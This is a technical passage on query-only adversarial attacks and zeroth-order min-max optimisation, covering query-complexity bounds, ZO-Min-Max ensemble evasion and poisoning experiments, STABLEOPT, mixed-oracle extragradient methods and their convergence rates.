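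The proof uses linear functions, which an attacker can learn completely from $d + 1$ exact answers. The difficulty comes from the random samples, so an attacker faces it if a deployed classifier adds fresh noise to its scores, but not if it returns the same score every time. *Minimax Oracle Call Complexity, Rounds and Admissible Noise in Zeroth-Order Optimization* (Loginov, Dvinskikh and colleagues, 2026) covers noisy values of strongly convex functions, which curve upwards at least at some fixed rate. If the curvature also has an upper limit and higher derivatives vary smoothly, the number of queries must grow with $d^2$. Additional smoothness improves the dependence on the required accuracy but not on $d$. Neither theorem gives a minimum number of queries for attacks on real classifiers, because the loss of a deep network is not convex and an attacker needs a wrong label rather than an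 optimum.

*Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (Głuch and Urbanke, 2020) considers an attacker that has unlimited computing power but sees only the labels the model returns. The attacker knows the data distribution, the true labels and the learning algorithm, but not the training set. After $q$ queries, it must commit to a rule for perturbing any input. The query complexity is the smallest $q$ that lets it achieve, with probability 0.99, at least half the error rate of an attacker who knows the classifier exactly.

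Their general lower bound rests on counting. With two classes, $q$ answers can come out in at most $2^q$ ways, so a deterministic attacker can end up with at most $2^q$ different rules. Suppose that any single rule works for at most a fraction $s$ of the classifiers that training might have produced. Then $2^q s$ must be at least 0.99, which gives

$$q \ge \log_2\frac{0.99}{s}.$$

If each rule works for one classifier in a million, the attacker needs at least 20 queries. A learning algorithm is safer against queries when its decision boundary depends more unpredictably on the training data.

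Two classifiers trained on the same data can take very different numbers of queries to attack. Głuch and Urbanke show this with two classes placed on parallel line segments. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training example, has a boundary whose local shape depends on nearby examples, so the number of queries an attacker needs to nearly match the success of a white-box attack grows in proportion to the number of training examples. A linear classifier on the same data has a straight boundary, which an attacker can locate with two binary searches regardless of the training set's size.

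For networks with quadratic units trained to tell apart two concentric spheres, there is an argument that an attacker needs a number of queries at least proportional to $d$. The proof covers only a simplified shape of the error region, and it is a conjecture that the real network is at least as hard to attack. The network's decision boundary is an ellipsoid with about $d^2$ parameters, so an attack with about $d^2$ queries probably exists.

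These bounds are compatible with the Square Attack's median of 11 queries on ResNet-50. The attacker in the theory must finish querying before it perturbs anything, and its rule for choosing perturbations must then work across the whole distribution. The Square Attack makes new queries for each image and stops as soon as the model mislabels it.

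## Attacking several hidden classifiers at once, and poisoning training data: the ZO-Min-Max algorithm

The query attacks described so far search for one thing, a change to an input. Some attacks involve a second variable that pulls the loss the other way, and the attacker then has to solve a min-max problem through queries. In *Min-Max Optimization without Gradients*, Liu and colleagues study

$$\min_{x \in X}\,\max_{y \in Y}\, f(x, y)$$

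for two kinds of access. In a one-sided black-box problem, the attacker can compute the exact gradient with respect to $y$ but can only query values of $f$ as $x$ changes. In a two-sided problem, it can only query values for both variables. Their algorithm, ZO-Min-Max (for "zeroth-order"), covers both cases. They use it for an evasion attack on several classifiers, which is one-sided, and for a poisoning attack, which is two-sided. In both, the attacker runs the whole computation and updates $x$ and $y$ itself.

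### How the algorithm works

The attacker picks a starting pair and two step sizes, $\alpha$ for $x$ and $\beta$ for $y$. Each round has three steps:

1. Estimate the gradient with respect to $x$ at the current pair, using queries in $q$ random directions. If $f$ is an average over many data samples, use a random batch of $b$ of them.
2. Move $x$ against the estimate and, as in PGD, project it back to the nearest point of the allowed set $X$.
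3. With the new $x$ in place, move $y$ along its own gradient and project it onto $Y$. The gradient is exact in a one-sided problem and estimated in a two-sided one.

In symbols, with hats for estimates, the two-sided version is

$$x_t = \mathrm{proj}_X\big(x_{t-1} - \alpha\,\hat\nabla_x f(x_{t-1}, y_{t-1})\big), \qquad y_t = \mathrm{proj}_Y\big(y_{t-1} + \beta\,\hat\nabla_y f(x_t, y_{t-1})\big).$$

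The algorithm takes only one step in $y$ per round instead of solving the inner problem. Each round takes less work, but $y$ lags behind the worst case for the current $x$, and on some functions the method never converges. Razaviyayn and colleagues give the example $f(x, y) = xy$, whose solution is $(0, 0)$. If both variables move at once with a step size of 0.1, every round multiplies the squared distance from the solution by 1.01. If they take turns, as in ZO-Min-Max, $(x, y)$ circles the solution without approaching it. Subtracting $y^2/2$ from $f$ makes the distance shrink by about 5% a round. The added term makes $f$ strongly concave in $y$, which the convergence guarantee for ZO-Min-Max also requires.

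### One perturbation against several classifiers

Suppose an attacker wants a single perturbation $x$ that gets many images past several classifiers. Let $F_{ij}(x)$ be the attack loss for images of class $i$ under classifier $j$. The loss for one image is the margin by which the true class outscores the best other class, or zero if the classifier gets the perturbed image wrong, and $F_{ij}(x)$ is the average over the images of the class. The attacker minimises these losses, the reverse of its role in robust training. The attacker needs only the two highest scores for each image, because the margin is positive only when the true class scores highest.

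Minimising the average of the losses could leave one stubborn classifier almost untouched. With $I$ classes and $J$ models, Liu and colleagues instead solve

$$\min_{x}\,\max_{w}\; \sum_{j=1}^{J}\sum_{i=1}^{I} w_{ij}\,F_{ij}(x) \;-\; \lambda\,\Big\|w - \tfrac{1}{IJ}\mathbf{1}\Big\|^2,$$

where the weights $w_{ij}$ are non-negative and add up to 1. The maximisation moves weight to the combinations of model and class with the highest losses, and the next step in $x$ concentrates on those. The penalty pulls the weights back towards equality. With $\lambda = 0$ the problem is to minimise the single worst loss, and as $\lambda$ grows it approaches minimising the average.

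No defender chooses $w$. The weights are the attacker's own record of where to concentrate its effort, and it has exact gradients for them because it wrote the part of the formula in which they appear:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial w_{ij}} = F_{ij}(x) - 2\lambda\Big(w_{ij} - \frac{1}{IJ}\Big).$$

The only unknown in this expression is the loss $F_{ij}(x)$. The attacker needs that value anyway, as the starting point of the forward differences in the next round, so computing the exact gradient requires no additional queries.

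Take two classifiers and one class, with losses of 3 and 1 and $\lambda = 5$. Write the weights as $0.5 + a$ and $0.5 - a$. The objective is then

$$3(0.5 + a) + (0.5 - a) - 5(a^2 + a^2) = 2 + 2a - 10a^2,$$

which peaks at $a = 0.1$, so the weights are 0.6 and 0.4. With $\lambda = 50$ they would be 0.51 and 0.49, and with $\lambda$ at 1 or below the harder classifier would get all the weight. At the peak the objective is 2.1, much closer to the average loss of 2 than to the worst loss of 3. For losses of this size, then, $\lambda = 5$ gives an attack that mostly minimises the average and leans somewhat towards the harder model. The algorithm also reaches these weights only gradually. With $\beta = 0.01$, the first step from equal weights gives 0.51 and 0.49, and if the losses stayed the same it would take 22 rounds to cover nine-tenths of the distance.

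The formula comes from *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019), later retitled *Adversarial Attack Generation Empowered by Min-Max Optimization*. The paper describes a white-box attack, in which the attacker knows the models' parameters and computes both gradients exactly. Its penalty has a factor of $\gamma/2$ where Liu and colleagues have $\lambda$, so setting $\gamma = 5$ in the example would give weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The table shows the attack on four networks trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, when the attacker may change each pixel by at most 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

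| Weights on the four models | Accuracy of A | Accuracy of B | Accuracy of C | Accuracy of D | Images that fool all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1.05% | 0.07% | 41.10% | 35.03% | 48.17% |
| Min-max | 2.47% | 0.37% | 7.39% | 5.81% | 90.16% |

With equal weights, some of the attack's effort goes to A and B, where it is hardly needed. The min-max version does about one percentage point worse on those two and around 30 points better on C and D. The weight on D rose to 0.45 early in the attack and fell to 0.3 once D had become easier to fool.

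The gain depends on defining success as fooling every target. Wang and colleagues also looked for single perturbations that would each fool a network on a whole group of ten CIFAR10 images. Against one network, the min-max attack fooled all ten images in 11.8% of groups, up from 4.5% with equal weights, but the share of individual images it fooled fell from 71.2% to 65.6%. An attacker who benefits from each fooled image separately would do better with equal weights.

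Using the same weights in a defender's training loop, where the maximisation gives more weight to whichever type of attack is currently strongest, brought a small benefit. For one MNIST network, accuracy under the stronger of two attacks was 73.4% with these weights and 72.2% with equal weights.

Liu and colleagues replaced the exact gradients in $x$ with estimates, each made from $q = 10$ random directions. They used a single perturbation to attack Inception-v3 and ResNet-50 on two classes of ImageNet photographs, with 20 images per class, giving four combinations of model and class. They set $\lambda = 5$, $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\beta = 0.01$. An earlier draft gives both 10 and 100 for $q$, but the published version gives only 10.

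The ZO-Min-Max paper counts one evaluation of $f$ as one query. The count is higher by the measure used for the attacks in the previous section, because each evaluation sends 40 images to two models. A round needs 11 evaluations, one at the current $x$ and one for each of 10 directions. That makes 880 individual queries per round, or 11 for each image on each model.

The final perturbation fooled each model on about 80% of the images of each class. The images that survived also took many steps to attack when white-box PGD could tailor a perturbation to each one, and images that were hard for one model tended to be hard for the other. Liu and colleagues compared their attack with three alternatives:

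| Method | Gradient in $x$ | Weights | Result compared with ZO-Min-Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| FO-Min-Max | Exact | One ascent step per round | Slightly lower attack loss on every combination |
| ZO-PGD | Estimated | Best weights at every queried point | Faster at first, almost the same in the end |
| ZO-Finite-Sum | Estimated | Always equal | Much higher loss on the hardest combination |

The final attack was thus only slightly weaker without exact gradients in $x$, but each round took 11 evaluations, whereas the white-box version needs one forward and one backward pass.

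The comparison with ZO-PGD suggests that this attack may not need a min-max algorithm. For given losses, each of the best weights is an equal share plus $F_{ij}/2\lambda$, minus a number common to all of them, with any negative result set to zero. The common number is chosen so that the weights sum to 1. In the example it is 0.2, which gives weights of $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$ and $0.6 - 0.2 = 0.4$. ZO-PGD finds the best weights at every point it queries, which takes almost no computation and no further queries, and leaves an ordinary minimisation over $x$. Liu and colleagues argue that solving the inner problem can take a lot of computation, which is true in general but not for this attack.

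### How close the algorithm gets to a solution

The convergence theorem allows $f$ to be nonconvex in $x$, so it can cover neural networks, but it requires $f$ to be strongly concave in $y$ and bounded below. The gradients of $f$ must be bounded and must not change faster than a fixed rate, a condition called smoothness. The sets of allowed $x$ and $y$ values must be convex and bounded.

The ensemble attack meets the condition in $w$, because the penalty curves downwards at the constant rate $2\lambda$. It does not strictly meet the smoothness condition, because the attack loss has a kink where an image changes from correctly classified to misclassified, and the ReLU units in both networks add many more. The theorem is therefore only a guide to how the attack should behave.

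For a problem that meets the conditions, the theorem limits how far the algorithm ends up from a stationary point, a pair where an exact step followed by projection would leave both variables in place. The measure $G(x, y)$ is the distance each variable would move in such a step, divided by the step size. Away from the edges of the allowed sets, $G$ is simply the gradient. Choose one of the $T$ pairs that the algorithm visits at random. If the step sizes and the smoothing width $\mu$ are small enough, then

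$$\mathbb{E}\,\|G(x, y)\|^2 = O\Big(\frac{1}{T} + \frac{1}{b} + \frac{d}{q}\Big).$$

The term $1/T$ reflects the distance from the starting point to a stationary one, and it goes to zero as the algorithm runs longer. The term $1/b$ comes from using a random batch of data instead of all of it. The ensemble attack used every image in every round, so it didn't have this error. The term $d/q$ is the variance of a gradient estimate from $q$ random directions in $d$ dimensions.

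With exact gradients and no sampling of data, only the $1/T$ term of the bound remains, and the algorithm converges. With estimated gradients, the bound never falls below $1/b + d/q$, however long the algorithm runs. Liu and colleagues observed this in the ensemble attack, where the measured gap fell at first and then levelled off above that of the white-box version.

The error persists because attacks tend to end at the edge of the allowed set, where the gradient is not zero and only the limit on the perturbation keeps $x$ from moving further. The variance of a gradient estimate is proportional to the squared gradient, so the error would vanish at a stationary point inside the set, provided $f$ involves no random sampling.

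Suppose both coordinates of $x$ must be at least 0 and the gradient is $(1, 2)$ everywhere, so the best point is the corner $(0, 0)$. A step from the corner using the exact gradient leads outside the set, and projection brings $x$ back to the corner. Suppose instead that each step estimates the gradient from one random direction whose coordinates are each 1 or −1. The direction $(1, -1)$ has slope $1 - 2 = -1$ and gives the estimate $(-1, 1)$. A step of size $\alpha$ against this estimate leads from the corner to $(\alpha, -\alpha)$, which projection turns into $(\alpha, 0)$, so $x$ has left the corner. The direction $(1, 1)$ gives the estimate $(3, 3)$ and moves $x$ back toward the corner. Over a long run, $x$ is away from the corner just over half the time.

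A smaller $\alpha$ keeps $x$ closer to the corner but does not make these departures rarer. Because $G$ is measured relative to the step size, it does not shrink either. Averaging over more directions helps because the average estimate is then usually close to $(1, 2)$.

Bringing all three terms down to some small $\epsilon$ therefore takes about $1/\epsilon$ rounds, each with a batch of $1/\epsilon$ samples and $d/\epsilon$ directions, or roughly $d/\epsilon^3$ evaluations in total. Later algorithms improve on this rate. If the perturbation has 268,203 coordinates, as an Inception-v3 input does, then $d/q$ is about 27,000 for the ensemble attack, so the bound does not explain why ten directions were enough in practice.

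The two-sided problem has a bound of the same order, plus a further error from estimating the gradient in $y$. The smoothing width must also be much smaller, at most $1/(d\sqrt{T})$ instead of the smaller of $1/\sqrt{d}$ and $1/\sqrt{T}$. For 100 dimensions and 50,000 rounds, the limit is about 0.00004. If a service rounded its answers to three decimals, differences over such short steps would be useless.

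Even an exact stationary point may not be the best solution, because it may be only a local optimum in $x$, as in ordinary training. Razaviyayn and colleagues add that this kind of stationarity does not depend on which player moves first. In their example $f(x, y) = 0.2xy - \cos y$, with $y$ between $-2\pi$ and $2\pi$, the best first move is $x = 0$ and the worst replies are $y = \pm\pi$. Neither pair is stationary, because with $y$ fixed, the first player could lower $f$ by changing $x$. This second problem does not arise when $f$ is smooth and concave in $y$, so under the theorem's assumptions a stationary pair is also stationary for the worst-case loss.

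### Poisoning a training set through queries

Liu and colleagues also attack through the training data, using the max-min form of poisoning, in which the attacker moves before the learner:

$$\max_{\|x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\;\min_{\theta}\; F_{\mathrm{tr}}(x, \theta) + \lambda\|\theta\|^2,$$

where $\theta$ stands for the learner's weights, $F_{\mathrm{tr}}$ is the training loss, and the attacker adds the same vector $x$ to every example it poisons. Putting a minus sign in front turns this into a min-max problem with $\theta$ in the place of $y$. The loss of logistic regression is convex, and with the penalty on $\theta$ the problem becomes strongly concave in that variable, as the theorem requires.

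The learner computes exact gradients for $\theta$ by backpropagation, but the attacker cannot. In the published version, the attacker knows that the learner minimises cross-entropy but not that the classifier is a logistic regression, so it cannot work out how the predictions depend on $\theta$. In the earlier draft, Liu and colleagues gave a different reason, that the attacker knows neither the training objective nor the clean data. Either way, the attacker has to predict how the learner will respond to each poison by imitating the training with estimated gradients. The problem is two-sided because the attacker simulates the learner.

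To estimate a gradient in $\theta$ for this simulation, the attacker must choose both the learner's weights and the poison, then observe the resulting training loss. A prediction service doesn't allow this, because its outputs all come from weights the owner has already trained. An attacker who could only submit data would have to wait for a full training run to evaluate each poison. One who could obtain similar data might train a substitute and use exact gradients for both variables. The two-sided problem fits an attacker who can run the learner's training code on chosen inputs but can't inspect the code, and such attackers are probably rare.

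The formula also only approximates the attacker's goal. It maximises the loss on the training set, which includes the poisoned examples, whereas a real poisoner would usually want the model to make mistakes on new, clean data. A poison could raise the training loss simply because the altered examples are impossible to fit, so the experiment measures accuracy on separate test data.

The synthetic data set had 1,000 examples with 100 features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Apart from a little noise, the label depended on whether the features added up to more than zero. Liu and colleagues used 700 examples for training and poisoned 15% of them, or 105. They ran 50,000 rounds with batches of 100 examples and five random directions for each gradient. Each round required 12 batch evaluations, for a total of 600,000, for a model with 100 weights.

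Without poisoned training data, the logistic regression classified 94% of the test data correctly. The attack reduced this to below 70%, about as far as the same attack with exact gradients. Five directions were enough to come close to this white-box result, although the measured gap again levelled off above zero. Poisoning only 5% of the training data still reduced accuracy substantially.

The attack had two advantages that a real poisoner might not have. First, the limit $\varepsilon = 2$ lets it shift every feature by two standard deviations. The sum of the 100 features, which determines the label, has a standard deviation of 10, and adding 2 to every feature raises it by 200. Changes this large would be easy to detect. Second, the training loss adds the average loss on the poisoned examples to the average loss on the clean ones, so the two groups count equally whatever their size. Each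 poisoned example therefore has almost six times the influence of a clean one at a poisoning rate of 15%, and 19 times at 5%. If the learner trains on that loss, the result for 5% is weak evidence about ordinary training, where every example counts the same.

The theorem also probably does not cover this run. The penalty, with $\lambda = 0.001$, contributes only 0.002 to the curvature in $\theta$. If the penalty were the only source of curvature, the theorem would require a $\beta$ below 0.00025, but the experiment used 0.05. The data add some curvature, but how much depends on $\theta$ and the poison. A larger penalty would strengthen the guarantee. Raising $\lambda$ to 1 also made the poisoned model more accurate, although accuracy without poison fell below 90%.

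### The Bayesian alternative

Some methods solve min-max problems from function values without estimating gradients. *Adversarially Robust Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Bogunovic, Jegelka and colleagues, 2018) introduces one called STABLEOPT, for functions that take a lot of time or resources to evaluate. It looks for a point whose value stays high even after an adversary moves the point a limited distance. For instance, the point might be the settings of a robot controller that is tuned in simulation but must still work on the real machine.

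STABLEOPT fits a Gaussian process, a type of statistical model, to all the values it has observed. At every point, the model gives an estimate of the function and a measure of uncertainty, which the method uses to compute upper and lower confidence bounds. In each round, the method picks the point with the best worst case under the upper bounds, then picks the perturbation of that point that is worst under the lower bounds, and queries the function at the perturbed point. At the end, it returns the point, among those it picked, with the best worst case under the lower bounds.

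This gives a stronger guarantee than ZO-Min-Max does. If the function is as smooth as the model assumes, then with high probability the result is within $\eta$ of the best worst-case value anywhere, and not merely near a stationary point. The cost is in the dimension $p$. For a common model of very smooth functions, Bogunovic and colleagues prove that any method needs a number of queries of order at least

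$$\frac{1}{\eta^2}\Big(\log\frac{1}{\eta}\Big)^{p/2},$$

and that STABLEOPT needs at most about the same expression with exponent $2p$. For $\eta = 0.1$, the logarithmic factor in the lower bound is 2.3 in two dimensions. In the 200 dimensions of the poisoning problem it exceeds $10^{36}$, although the theorem holds the dimension fixed and its hidden constants may change with it.

Liu and colleagues compared ZO-Min-Max with STABLEOPT on the poisoning attack, where ZO-Min-Max reached a much lower test accuracy within 500 seconds. It also did better on a two-variable test function from the work on STABLEOPT, using the same number of queries per round and less computing time. This second result is more surprising because Bayesian methods like STABLEOPT are designed for small problems, but it covers only one function. The poisoning experiment compared the methods by running time, and STABLEOPT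 spends much of its time updating its model and choosing the next query. An attacker who pays for each query but has plenty of computing power would need a comparison at equal numbers of queries.

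## Training by backpropagation against an attacker who only queries

In the ensemble and poisoning attacks, the attacker runs the whole min-max computation. In a training loop, the defender could instead update a network using exact gradients while the attacker searches for adversarial examples using only function values. *Zeroth-Order Algorithms for Smooth Saddle-Point Problems* (Sadiev, Beznosikov and colleagues, 2020) gives this setting as a motivation for "1/2th-order" methods, which use a first-order oracle for one player and a zeroth-order oracle for the other.

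### The mixed oracle

The method treats both variables as one point $z = (x, y)$ and moves against the vector

$$F(z) = \big(\nabla_x f(x,y),\; -\nabla_y f(x,y)\big).$$

Because of the minus sign, a step against $F$ lowers $f$ through $x$ and raises it through $y$. If $x$ has $d_x$ coordinates and $y$ has $d_y$, estimating all of $F$ by forward differences takes $d_x + d_y + 1$ function values. The mixed oracle estimates only the first part:

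$$\tilde g(z) = \Big(\frac{1}{\tau}\sum_{i=1}^{d_x}\big[f(x+\tau e_i, y) - f(x,y)\big]e_i,\; -\nabla_y f(x,y)\Big),$$

where $\tau$ is the width of the differences. This takes $d_x + 1$ values and one exact gradient.

The theory assumes that the minimising player makes the queries. In training, however, the defender minimises over the weights $\theta$ with exact gradients, and the attacker maximises over $\delta$ through queries. Setting $x = \delta$ and $y = \theta$ and replacing the loss $f$ with $-f$ swaps the roles, so that the attacker minimises through queries and the defender maximises with exact gradients. If $f$ is convex in $\theta$ and concave in $\delta$, then $-f$ is convex in $\delta$ and concave in $\theta$, as the theory requires.

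The change of sign also reverses the order of moves, because

$$\min_\delta \max_\theta\, (-f) = -\max_\delta \min_\theta\, f,$$

and on the right the attacker chooses first. This makes no difference if $f$ has a saddle point. For $(x-y)^2$, which has none, the order decided whether the result was 1/4 or 0.

Suppose a model has 1,000 weights and the perturbation has 100 coordinates. Estimating both gradients takes 1,101 function values, while the mixed oracle takes 101 and one exact gradient in the weights. Estimating the gradient in the weights instead, and computing the one in the perturbation exactly, would take 1,001 function values. Exact gradients therefore save the most function values when they are used for the variable with more coordinates.

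### The extragradient steps and their guarantee

Each round computes $\tilde g$ twice. In the simplest version, which measures distances in the ordinary way, the steps are:

1. From the current point $z_k$, take a trial step to $z_{k+1/2} = \mathrm{proj}\big(z_k - \gamma\,\tilde g(z_k)\big)$.
2. Compute $\tilde g$ at the trial point, return to $z_k$, and take the real step to $z_{k+1} = \mathrm{proj}\big(z_k - \gamma\,\tilde g(z_{k+1/2})\big)$.

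The trial step lets each player respond to the other's expected next position. On $f(x,y) = xy$, the alternating steps of ZO-Min-Max never converge, but extragradient steps of size 0.1 shrink the squared distance from the solution by about 1% a round. Extragradient therefore does not need strong concavity.

After $N$ rounds the algorithm returns the average of the trial points, $(\bar x, \bar y)$. The theorem measures its quality by the gap

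$$\max_{y'} f(\bar x, y') - \min_{x'} f(x', \bar y),$$

which is the total that the two players could gain by each switching to a best reply. It is zero exactly at a saddle point. The theorem assumes that $f$ is convex in $x$ and concave in $y$, that $F$ changes at a rate of at most $L$, and that the allowed sets are convex and bounded, with half the squared distance between any two points at most $D^2$. If $\gamma \le 1/2L$, the expected gap is at most

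$$\frac{D^2}{\gamma N} + 2D\sqrt{d_x}\Big(L\tau + \frac{2\Delta}{\tau}\Big) + 9\gamma\Big(\sigma^2 + d_x L^2\tau^2 + \frac{2 d_x\Delta^2}{\tau^2}\Big).$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance from using random data samples, and $\Delta$ is the largest other error in an answer, such as rounding. The first term falls as the algorithm runs longer. The others come from imperfect gradients, and $d_y$ appears in none of them.

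A corollary states that, with small enough $\tau$ and $\Delta$, reaching a gap of $\epsilon$ takes a number of oracle calls of order

$$\max\Big\{\frac{LD^2}{\epsilon},\; \frac{\sigma^2D^2}{\epsilon^2}\Big\}.$$

Each call needs $d_x + 1$ function values, so the number of queries grows with the dimension of the queried player's variable alone. Each call also needs one exact gradient.

These conditions are hard to meet for images. For the 268,203 coordinates of an Inception-v3 input, with $L = D = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the width $\tau$ must be around 0.0002 and the answers must be accurate to about $4 \times 10^{-8}$. A round takes 536,408 queries. Using random directions would take fewer queries per step, but the theorem does not cover them. Sadiev and colleagues explain that the variance of the resulting gradient estimates depends on the size of the gradient, which cancels the theoretical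 advantage of the trial step.

### An example with one weight and one perturbation

Let the loss be

$$f(\theta, \delta) = \frac{\theta^2}{2} + \theta\delta - \frac{\delta^2}{2}.$$

It is convex in $\theta$ and concave in $\delta$, with its saddle point at $(0, 0)$. The defender's exact gradient is $\theta + \delta$. The attacker's true gradient is $\theta - \delta$, but a forward difference gives

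$$\frac{f(\theta, \delta+\tau) - f(\theta,\delta)}{\tau} = \theta - \delta - \frac{\tau}{2}.$$

With $\tau = 0.1$, $\gamma = 0.25$ and a starting point of $(1, 0)$, the defender's gradient is 1 and the attacker's estimate is 0.95, so the trial point is $(0.75, 0.2375)$. At the trial point, the gradient is 0.9875 and the estimate is 0.4625, so the real step from $(1, 0)$ leads to about $(0.753, 0.116)$.

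The algorithm converges to the point where both values are zero, which requires $\theta = -\delta$ and $\theta - \delta = \tau/2$. This point is $(\tau/4, -\tau/4)$, or $(0.025, -0.025)$ for $\tau = 0.1$. Each round brings the players about 24% closer to it, so more rounds do not bring them to the saddle point. The defender's weight is wrong even though its gradient is exact, because the defender has adapted to an attacker whose position is wrong.

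The loss at the resting point is $-0.000625$. An attacker with exact gradients would respond to $\theta = 0.025$ with $\delta = 0.025$ and raise the loss to $+0.000625$. A defender who used the query attacker for both training and evaluation would therefore slightly overestimate the model's robustness.

The gap here is $\tau^2/8 = 0.00125$. If both numbers must lie between −1 and 1, then $D = 2$ and $L = \sqrt{2}$, and the theorem's bound never falls below about 0.63 at the largest allowed step size. The bound is loose because it must cover every convex-concave loss. A symmetric difference would remove the error, since it is exact for quadratic functions.

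### When one gradient comes free

In some problems the queries that estimate one gradient also reveal the other exactly. The example in the paper is the method of Lagrange multipliers, which minimises $f(x)$ subject to constraints $g_i(x) \le 0$ by solving

$$\max_{\lambda \ge 0}\;\min_x\; f(x) + \sum_i \lambda_i\, g_i(x).$$

Each multiplier $\lambda_i$ weights the violation of a constraint $g_i(x) \le 0$. The derivative of the Lagrangian with respect to $\lambda_i$ is $g_i(x)$, which the solver already queries to compute the differences in $x$. For example, if the problem is to minimise $x^2$ subject to $1 - x \le 0$, a query at $x = 0.5$ returns 0.25 for the objective and 0.5 for the constraint, and the constraint value is the exact gradient in $\lambda$.

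The queries must return each constraint separately. The theorem for the mixed oracle needs bounded sets, but the multipliers can be arbitrarily large, so a solver who wants the theorem's guarantee has to cap them. In this example the solution is $x = 1$ with $\lambda = 2$, so any cap above 2 would work.

The ensemble attack has the same structure, since the gradient for each classifier's weight is that classifier's loss. Gu and Xu (2024), in *Zeroth-Order Stochastic Mirror Descent Algorithms for Minimax Excess Risk Optimization*, look for a model that does well on the worst of several data distributions, after subtracting the lowest loss achievable on each. Their objective is also linear in the weights on the distributions, so they estimate gradients only for the model. They prove that when the losses are convex, the error after $t$ rounds falls like $1/\sqrt{t}$. Other later methods, including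 those in *One-Point Gradient-Free Methods for Smooth and Non-Smooth Saddle-Point Problems* (2021) and *New First-Order Algorithms for Stochastic Variational Inequalities* (2021), estimate the gradients of both players.

### How well the theory fits neural networks

A defender who trains a network by backpropagation can get the exact gradient with respect to $\delta$ with little extra work, while estimating it by forward differences for one Inception-v3 image would take 268,204 forward passes. The defender therefore has no reason to simulate the attacker without gradients just because a real attacker lacks them.

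The mixed oracle makes more sense when something between the perturbation and the network has no usable gradient. For example, the attacker might control the position of a lamp in a scene that a rendering program turns into an image. Backpropagation then gives the gradient with respect to the weights but not the lamp's position, because it stops at the image.

It could also describe a service that retrains while a real attacker queries it. But in the second half of each round, the attacker's queries must reach the model with its trial weights, so the service would have to deploy those weights, answer the queries, and then restore the old weights. The two players would also have to synchronize their updates and use the agreed step size, though neither has a reason to.

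The assumption of a convex-concave loss is a more basic obstacle. A deep network's loss is not convex in its weights, and even logistic regression's loss, $\log(1 + e^{-y\,w\cdot(x+\delta)})$, is convex in the attacker's perturbation $\delta$ instead of concave. This is why the worst perturbation of the two-feature classifier was at a corner of the allowed set. If the attacker chooses probabilities over a fixed list of perturbations, the expected loss is linear in those probabilities and therefore concave. One query per perturbation then gives the exact gradient, but an input with many features has far too many corners to list.

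The one-sided theorem for ZO-Min-Max makes weaker assumptions. After a change of sign, it requires the loss to be strongly convex in the weights and allows any smooth, bounded dependence on the perturbation, so logistic regression with a penalty on the weights can qualify. However, the result then applies to an attacker who moves first, whereas an evasion attacker moves after the model is trained.

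Sadiev and colleagues run their experiments on a matrix game, so they do not test the fit to deep learning. Each player spreads probability over 200 options, and the payoff is $y^\top C x$. One row of $C$ has entries between 5 and 10, except for a single entry between 1 and 5. All other rows have entries between 0 and 1. The single entry is the smallest in its row and the largest in its column, so the game has a saddle point where each player picks one option with certainty. Because the payoff is linear in each variable, forward differences are exact for any $\tau$, and the bias in the quadratic example cannot occur.

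According to the abstract, the paper tests the 1/2th-order methods, but the experiments compare only oracles that estimate both gradients. The paper gives a theorem for the mixed oracle but no experimental results. According to the introduction, training against zeroth-order attacks gives the same robustness as training against more laborious attacks and is up to three times faster. The works cited for this claim, including ZOO, are about attacks on networks that are already trained.

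### How many queries min-max methods need

Most other work on zeroth-order min-max methods doesn't assume that $f$ is convex in $x$, but still assumes that it is strongly concave in $y$. The goal is a point where the gradient of the worst-case loss $\Phi(x) = \max_y f(x,y)$ has length at most $\epsilon$. The rates depend on the condition number $\kappa$, the ratio of the fastest rate at which the gradient of $f$ can change to the guaranteed curvature of $f$ in $y$. In the ensemble attack, a larger penalty on the weights lowers $\kappa$.

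ZO-Min-Max needs about $d/\epsilon^6$ queries, where $d = d_x + d_y$. (The earlier figure of $d/\epsilon^3$ is the same rate, with $\epsilon$ limiting the squared length.) *Zeroth-Order Algorithms for Nonconvex Minimax Problems with Improved Complexities* (Wang, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) reduced this to a multiple of $d/\epsilon^2$ when function values are exact. Its simpler algorithm, ZO-GDA, takes one step for each player per round and needs $\kappa^5 d/\epsilon^2$ queries. ZO-GDMSA takes about $\kappa\log(1/\epsilon)$ steps in $y$ for every step in $x$, which keeps $y$ close to the worst case and reduces the power of $\kappa$ from five to at most two.

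Part of the improvement comes from letting $x$ take any value, as Wang and colleagues do, while ZO-Min-Max keeps it in a bounded set. Without a boundary, the noise in the estimates disappears as $x$ approaches a stationary point, and about $2d_x$ random directions per step are enough at any accuracy. An attacker whose perturbation ends up on the boundary of the allowed set does not benefit from this. The proof in the 2020 version also bounds the gradient in $y$ by the gap between the current value and the maximum value, which is valid only if the maximum lies in the interior of the allowed set.

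When each query uses a random data sample, the number of queries ZO-GDMSA needs rises to about $\kappa^2 d/\epsilon^4$. *Gradient Free Minimax Optimization* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) reduces the power of $\epsilon$ through variance reduction. Its algorithm, ZO-VRGDA, occasionally estimates the gradient accurately from a large batch. Between these estimates, it measures only how the gradient estimate changes from one point to the next, using the same samples and directions at both. Estimates at nearby points are similar, so the measured change is small and contains little noise.

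ZO-VRGDA needs $\kappa^3 d/\epsilon^3$ queries, fewer than ZO-GDMSA when $\epsilon$ is below $1/\kappa$. However, it requires the loss on each sample to be concave in $y$, and the gradient of that loss to change at a limited rate on average over the samples. It must also evaluate the same sample twice, which a defender can do with its training data but an attacker cannot do with a service that adds fresh noise to every answer. Acc-ZOMDA, a method from the same year, has an extra factor of $\sqrt{d}$ in its query count, according to *Zeroth-Order Alternating Gradient Descent Ascent Algorithms* (2022).

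The table leaves out constants, so it shows only how the costs grow.

| Method | Main assumptions | Function values | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZO-Min-Max | Strongly concave in $y$, both sets bounded | Sampled | $d/\epsilon^6$ |
| ZO-GDMSA | Strongly concave in $y$, $x$ unconstrained | Exact | $\kappa\,(d_x + \kappa d_y\log\tfrac1\epsilon)/\epsilon^2$ |
| ZO-GDMSA, stochastic | The same | Sampled | $\kappa\,(d_x + \kappa d_y\log\tfrac1\epsilon)/\epsilon^4$ |
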